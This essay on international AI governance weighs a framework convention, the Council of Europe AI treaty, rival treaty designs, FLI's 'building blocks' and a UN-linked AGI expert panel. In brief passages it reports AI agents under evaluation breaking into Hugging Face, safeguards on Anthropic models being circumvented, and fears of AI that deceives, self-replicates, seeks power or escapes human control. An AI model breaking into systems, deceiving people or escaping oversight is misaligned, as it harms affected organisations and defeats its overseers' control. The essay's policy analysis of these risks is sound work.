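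A framework convention would postpone much of the agreement on detailed duties, at least for the most dangerous systems. Villalobos and Maas would include such duties only where there is enough political will and technical certainty. As evidence that states share common ground, they cite the two General Assembly resolutions, which endorse AI that respects human rights, benefits everyone and is "safe, secure, and trustworthy". But governments can endorse those principles without agreeing on any particular ban.

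The two authors cite a study of American and Chinese perspectives, the EU's AI Act and a 2017 open letter on autonomous weapons to support the view that some AI should be off limits. The AI Act prohibits certain practices, such as social scoring, but those prohibitions concern how people use AI rather than how capable it is. The letter came from the founders of technology companies. None of this shows that states are ready to ban a class of frontier systems. If they are not, the issue goes to a protocol, and the hybrid becomes an ordinary framework convention on that issue, with the usual delays.

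The incentives are a partial solution, because a government that cares little about a red line might accept it in return for computing power or market access. They are most persuasive to countries that lack these. The United States and China, whose developers the red lines would mainly restrict, have much less to gain.

Reciprocity is another difficulty, because a framework convention's duties normally apply to each member regardless of what the others do. A state that fears losing a race will want its restraint to depend on its rivals' restraint, as arms control treaties often allow. A hybrid could attach such conditions to its red lines, but its drafters would then face the difficult negotiations over verification that a vague first treaty was supposed to postpone.

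### The Council of Europe's convention

States already have one framework convention on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. Villalobos and Maas call it a significant achievement but think it pays too little attention to the risks of advanced models and mostly repeats states' existing duties. They also object to its exceptions and restricted membership.

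The treaty's text supports much of this, though the exception for private companies is narrower than it sounds. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state must still address the risks, but it can do so either by applying the convention's duties or by taking "other appropriate measures". In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Vladislava Stoyanova of Lund University describes the treaty as covering both groups and attributes the way it does so to the setting in which states negotiated it. The International Commission of Jurists is more critical, saying in the International Bar Association's *Creating the legal limits for AI* that states will have "a wide discretion" over whether the convention applies to private actors.

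The security exceptions are broader. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although other international law still binds them, and the convention does not cover national defence. Research and development are also exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption matters for frontier AI because systems can cause harm during testing. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in summer 2026 were still under evaluation, and lawyers could dispute whether a break-in at a company counts as such interference.

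The convention requires each member to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Because each member decides for itself, this is far weaker than a shared red line.

The Council's members, the EU and the other states that took part in the negotiations could sign the convention from the start. Any other state needs an invitation, which requires the unanimous consent of the existing parties. Hernández Ramos nevertheless maintains in *The Difficult Road to the Framework Convention* that its drafters designed it as a universal legal framework. Villalobos and Maas expect many states to stay away because those states had little part in writing it. The two cite the Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime, which India has declined to sign partly for that reason.

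In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), the Berlin think tank GPPi agrees with Villalobos and Maas that the exemptions will probably make the convention less effective and that China's absence raises questions about its legitimacy. Villalobos and Maas also feared that the convention might adapt poorly over time, but GPPi argues that the negotiators' compromises made it more accessible and better able to keep up with new technology.

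The Council of Europe convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, and takes effect about three months after the fifth. In March 2026, a year and a half after the convention opened for signature, the Wikipedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still described its entry into force as a future event. The delay is an awkward precedent for the FCAI, because the states involved were mostly like-minded and the convention's duties were already vague.

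Mauricio Figueroa doubts that a better treaty would solve the problem. In SCL's *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that a handful of corporations hold power that extends far beyond ordinary business, and that domestic contract and intellectual property law help them keep it. An FCAI would bind states, so it would reach these companies only through national law.

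### Rival treaty designs

The closest alternative is another framework convention, proposed by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024). It aims to share the benefits of AI, reduce severe global risks, and ensure that the world can make legitimate and effective decisions about AI's future. They also outline a protocol on risks to public safety and security, and describe their recommendations as preliminary. Villalobos and Maas present their chapter as a complement to this plan, with more detail on treaty design.

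*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, takes the opposite approach and proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty". The treaty would set a threshold of computing power above which developers would come under strict oversight. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of their models, information security and internal governance, and could pause development if the risks became unacceptable.

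This treaty would avoid some of the trouble with a ban on longer-range planning. Computing power is easier to measure than planning ability, and a developer could continue as long as it passed its audits. The threshold would still need regular revision, because developers keep finding ways to get more capable models from the same computing power. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as an unacceptable risk, and a government might not accept that decision from foreign auditors if it meant its own leading company had to stop.

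The conditional treaty also offers less to countries that build no frontier models, whereas the FCAI's wider scope allows a bargain over access and benefits. States could combine the two designs by making the computing threshold and the power to pause part of the hybrid's detailed obligations, but they would then have to settle the most contentious questions before the convention opened for signature.

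## From research to advocacy at the Future of Life Institute and the United Nations

Since he joined FLI, Villalobos's main work has been persuading states to negotiate on such questions. Most of his publications there are co-written. He and eight others wrote a report on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across most cognitive tasks. He also co-wrote a December 2025 paper, *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, with at least seven others. In June 2026 his team at FLI published an *AI Fact Sheet for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, which described for delegations what the newest systems could do.

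This makes it hard to separate his own views from FLI's, although FLI made its main demand before he joined. In its *FLI AI Summit Recommendations* (2023), FLI asked governments to set up a working group to draft a blueprint for a new global agency. According to its *Policy and Research* page, FLI still campaigns at the UN for an agency, as well as a treaty on autonomous weapons. The treaty might not be an example of the piecemeal approach that Villalobos and Maas criticise, because it could be a protocol to an existing framework convention, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. FLI co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials urged states to negotiate at that convention's review conference.

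### FLI's seven building blocks

FLI runs a website, *Global Governance of AI*, that lists Villalobos first among its contacts. The site divides an international regime for AI into seven "building blocks" and briefly describes each. In practice, states would be expected to do roughly the following.

| Building block | What states would have to do |
|---|---|
| Red lines | Ban certain practices, such as developing AI that replicates itself, seeks power or helps to build weapons |
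| Safety standards | Turn broad principles into technical requirements for developers, and keep them consistent across countries |
| Technical cooperation | Share research on safety and verification, and help other countries build expertise |
| Emergency response | Prepare a joint response to events such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid |
| Benefit sharing | Give countries without frontier developers a share of the gains |
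| Compliance mechanisms | Let others verify that they keep the rules, and accept enforcement if they do not |
| Institutional arrangements | Create or empower one or more bodies to implement and enforce the rules |

The blocks depend on one another. A ban on self-replicating AI, for example, needs a standard that defines replication, a way to check whether a developer has broken the ban, and a body that can respond to violations. FLI expects rival states to hesitate to sign an agreement without reliable and private ways to check compliance, and it considers mechanisms built into chips a promising option. It also expects many countries behind the frontier to join only if they get a share of the benefits.

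FLI bases the scheme mainly on three studies: the 2023 review, the framework convention proposed by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, and a comparison of international regimes by Villalobos, Maas and Winter. The comparison is still forthcoming, presumably as the book Villalobos is leading, so outsiders cannot yet judge how well it supports the scheme.

Maas and Villalobos's review sorted institutions into seven models by function. FLI's blocks look similar, but they are the parts of a regime, and institutions are only one of them. FLI's arrangement is more useful to negotiators, who need to know what rules they want before they can design a body to apply them. FLI has nevertheless already taken a position on a question the review left open, maintaining that managing AI's risks and sharing its benefits "will require one or more international institutions" to enforce rules.

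### Where FLI found gaps

For each block, FLI rates existing initiatives as sufficient, insufficient or nonexistent, and it gives a reason when an initiative does at least something. In an early version of the site, from before the UN's scientific panel began work, FLI found no initiatives on compliance or emergency response. A later version of *Global Governance of AI*, with a 2025 copyright notice, has rating tables for both blocks. This change alone doesn't show that anyone had filled the gaps, since most of the ratings in a table can be poor. FLI has since revamped the site again. In its mid-2026 newsletter, *What does global governance of AI look like?*, it announced an "AI Treaty Builder", a tool that lets visitors assemble an agreement from its components.

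The compliance gap remained in late 2026. The main American measures are domestic and voluntary. In June President Trump signed an order setting up a 30-day review of some frontier systems before release, and in September technology executives accepted a code of conduct. Neither lets other governments check what developers are doing. On 23 November, as AFP reported in La Nación's *¿Un mecanismo global para frenar los riesgos de la inteligencia artificial?*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with credible independent oversight.

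An episode in June shows the effect of having no joint emergency procedure. The US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, reportedly because researchers at Amazon had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. FLI reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic restored widespread access the next day. Whether or not the order was justified, one government made a decision that affected users everywhere, and no international procedure required it to share its evidence or consult anyone.

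### The report on artificial general intelligence

Villalobos's most prominent work at the UN came through the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly (UNCPGA), a group of former presidents founded in 1992. The council is not a UN organ, and its recommendations are not binding. At a meeting in Seoul in 2024, it called for a panel of AGI experts. Jerome Glenn, head of the Millennium Project, a futures research group, chaired the panel. Its members included Villalobos, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue, and FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

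The council instructed the panel to stress the urgency of the issue, and did not ask it whether the UN should act on AGI. The terms of reference also described a special session of the General Assembly as probably the fastest and most cost-effective way to start a global dialogue. The panel printed these terms in *Gobernanza de la Transición hacia la Inteligencia Artificial General (IAG)* (2025), the Spanish edition of its report. In September 2024, the Millennium Project had already asked for a session in an open letter with 230 signatories, according to Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* (2024). The panel's call for a session is therefore weaker as independent expert advice than its members' reputations suggest.

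The panel argues that governments have to start building institutions before anyone knows exactly what AGI will look like, because that work takes years and all nine members think developers could achieve AGI this decade. Today's risks come mostly from people misusing AI, but the panel fears that AGI could also form and carry out harmful plans by itself, and that people might never regain control. It also warns of weapons of mass destruction, attacks on infrastructure and a concentration of wealth and power. Bad management could also deprive humanity of AGI's medical and economic benefits.

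The General Assembly would hold a session on AGI and consider four further proposals there:

- A global observatory would track progress towards AGI and give states early warnings. It would draw on the UN's scientific panel.
- An international system would identify best practices and certify that AGI is secure and trustworthy, which includes checking that it is under control and doesn't deceive people.
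- A UN framework convention would set shared objectives, with flexible protocols to follow. It would sort AGI into tiers of risk, with measures ranging from standards and licences to joint research facilities for riskier systems, and it would contain red lines.
- A feasibility study would examine whether the UN needs an AGI agency, perhaps one like the IAEA.

Certification is the least convincing of these. The panel itself writes that leading developers have "no viable proposal so far" for preventing the gravest risks with high confidence. If developers don't know how to make AGI safe, inspectors would struggle to certify that it is, and a certificate could falsely reassure governments. Inspectors could still certify narrower things, such as how well a company protects its models from theft.

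The proposals became firmer as people repeated them. In the body of the UNCPGA report, the panel asks only for a study of an agency, but in the conclusion it describes a dedicated agency as part of its approach. The panel wanted states to consider its ideas, but slides in The Millennium Project's *AGI governance* (2025) called for a General Assembly meeting "to discuss and agree to" them. NDTV went further in *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action*, attributing the warning to the United Nations itself.

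### What has become of the five proposals

The panel presented its report to the council in Bratislava in April 2025. When the report was published on 28 May, the Millennium Project announced in *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) that it had also been formally submitted to the president of the General Assembly. In *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), a post on his blog dw2, David Wood was sympathetic to the report and urged people to lobby their foreign ministries, though he had publicly doubted that the Assembly would ever pay enough attention.

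A year later, there was little evidence to counter his doubts. In March 2026, Fucsko's *A Necessary Precaution* (2026) was still arguing for a special session, after the Club of Rome had called for one in an open letter. In May, Glenn's slides for the Council of Presidents, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), listed the session among the ideas for discussion. Member states had not yet requested it.

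The UN's scientific panel does some of what the observatory would do, but it covers AI in general. Glenn quotes Bengio, the panel's co-chair, as regretting that it had no working group on AGI. According to Bengio, most members cared more about present harms, inequality and human rights, and both academics and members with industry ties resisted material on more hypothetical dangers. He expected the panel to mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that might follow. But the panel raised loss of control in its July report and devoted a brief to it after the Hugging Face break-in, which seems to have done more to change the agenda than the AGI report did.

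No international certification system exists. The convention has reached the drafting stage outside the UN, but states have not begun to negotiate it. Glenn lists a "Draft UN Treaty on AI and AGI" as work by FLI under Villalobos's leadership. This would be his most direct attempt so far to turn his research into law.

The agency is further off, as Glenn was still proposing a UN resolution in May 2026 to create a committee that would produce the feasibility study. Some support has since come from industry. FLI reports that in June, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki proposed an international body with the authority to slow frontier development when necessary.

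### How the advocacy differs from the research

The AGI report draws heavily on the 2023 review. The panel considers the UN exceptionally well qualified to help scientists agree on the risks, build political consensus, coordinate policy, promote standards or safeguards, respond to emergencies and perhaps run joint safety research. These roles closely match the first six models in the review, in the same order, although the review's fourth model involves enforcing restrictions, which is much stronger than promoting safeguards. Villalobos may well have contributed the list. However, the panel uses it to argue for a single organisation, while the review used it to separate functions that different bodies might perform.

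The panel also proposes a framework convention, but its details come from other work. Its tiers of risk resemble those of Cass-Beggs and colleagues, whom the panel cites. They would leave low-risk AI without international rules, license higher-risk systems and restrict the riskiest most tightly. Like Villalobos and Maas, the panel also wants red lines and incentives to comply. But it does not specify which duties the convention should contain from the start, which is the main point of their hybrid design.

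Maas and Villalobos had warned of a trend away from treaties and new bodies, which the panel does not discuss. Their review left the choice of host open, but the panel thinks only the UN currently seems well placed to represent every country and reduce geopolitical divisions. The panel also does not mention how long protocols usually take, which is a serious omission because it thinks developers could achieve AGI this decade.

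The panel did keep some of the doubts, admitting that nobody can predict AGI's development with much precision and that governing it would be far more complex than governing nuclear energy. FLI was more confident on its early website, where it said the world had built such regimes "numerous times in the past" for other technologies and could do so again. Maas and Villalobos had cautioned against this kind of reasoning from older institutions.

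Advocates can reply that a diplomat has to put one proposal to a vote and so can't list several hosts as a review can. A short report for former presidents also has no room for every caveat. The panel was quite careful about the agency, since a feasibility study would answer some of the questions the review had left to later research. The reply is weaker as a defense of leaving out the history of delays, which would have strengthened the panel's case for starting early.

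### Objections to new UN powers

The American government objects to global governance of AI as such. Others doubt that the major powers could agree even if Washington were willing to talk. An analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2024) traced the powers' differences to internet regulation, where China's extensive censorship and state control have little in common with Western approaches. Those differences had already made elections for the leadership of the International Telecommunication Union more contentious. Carnegie expected similar disputes over AI, so it concentrated on managing a fragmented set of regimes. Two years later, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* described a wider split.

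Some scholars would choose a dispersed system even without this rivalry. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues for many centres that work in parallel and revise their rules as they learn. Dispersed systems like this suit standards and research better than red lines.

American opposition would block some of the five proposals more than others. Under the UN Charter, a majority of member states can request a special session of the General Assembly, and the Assembly has already appointed the scientific panel over an American objection. Willing governments could also pay for an observatory or a feasibility study. But no majority could make the United States join a treaty or admit an agency's inspectors to a laboratory in California.
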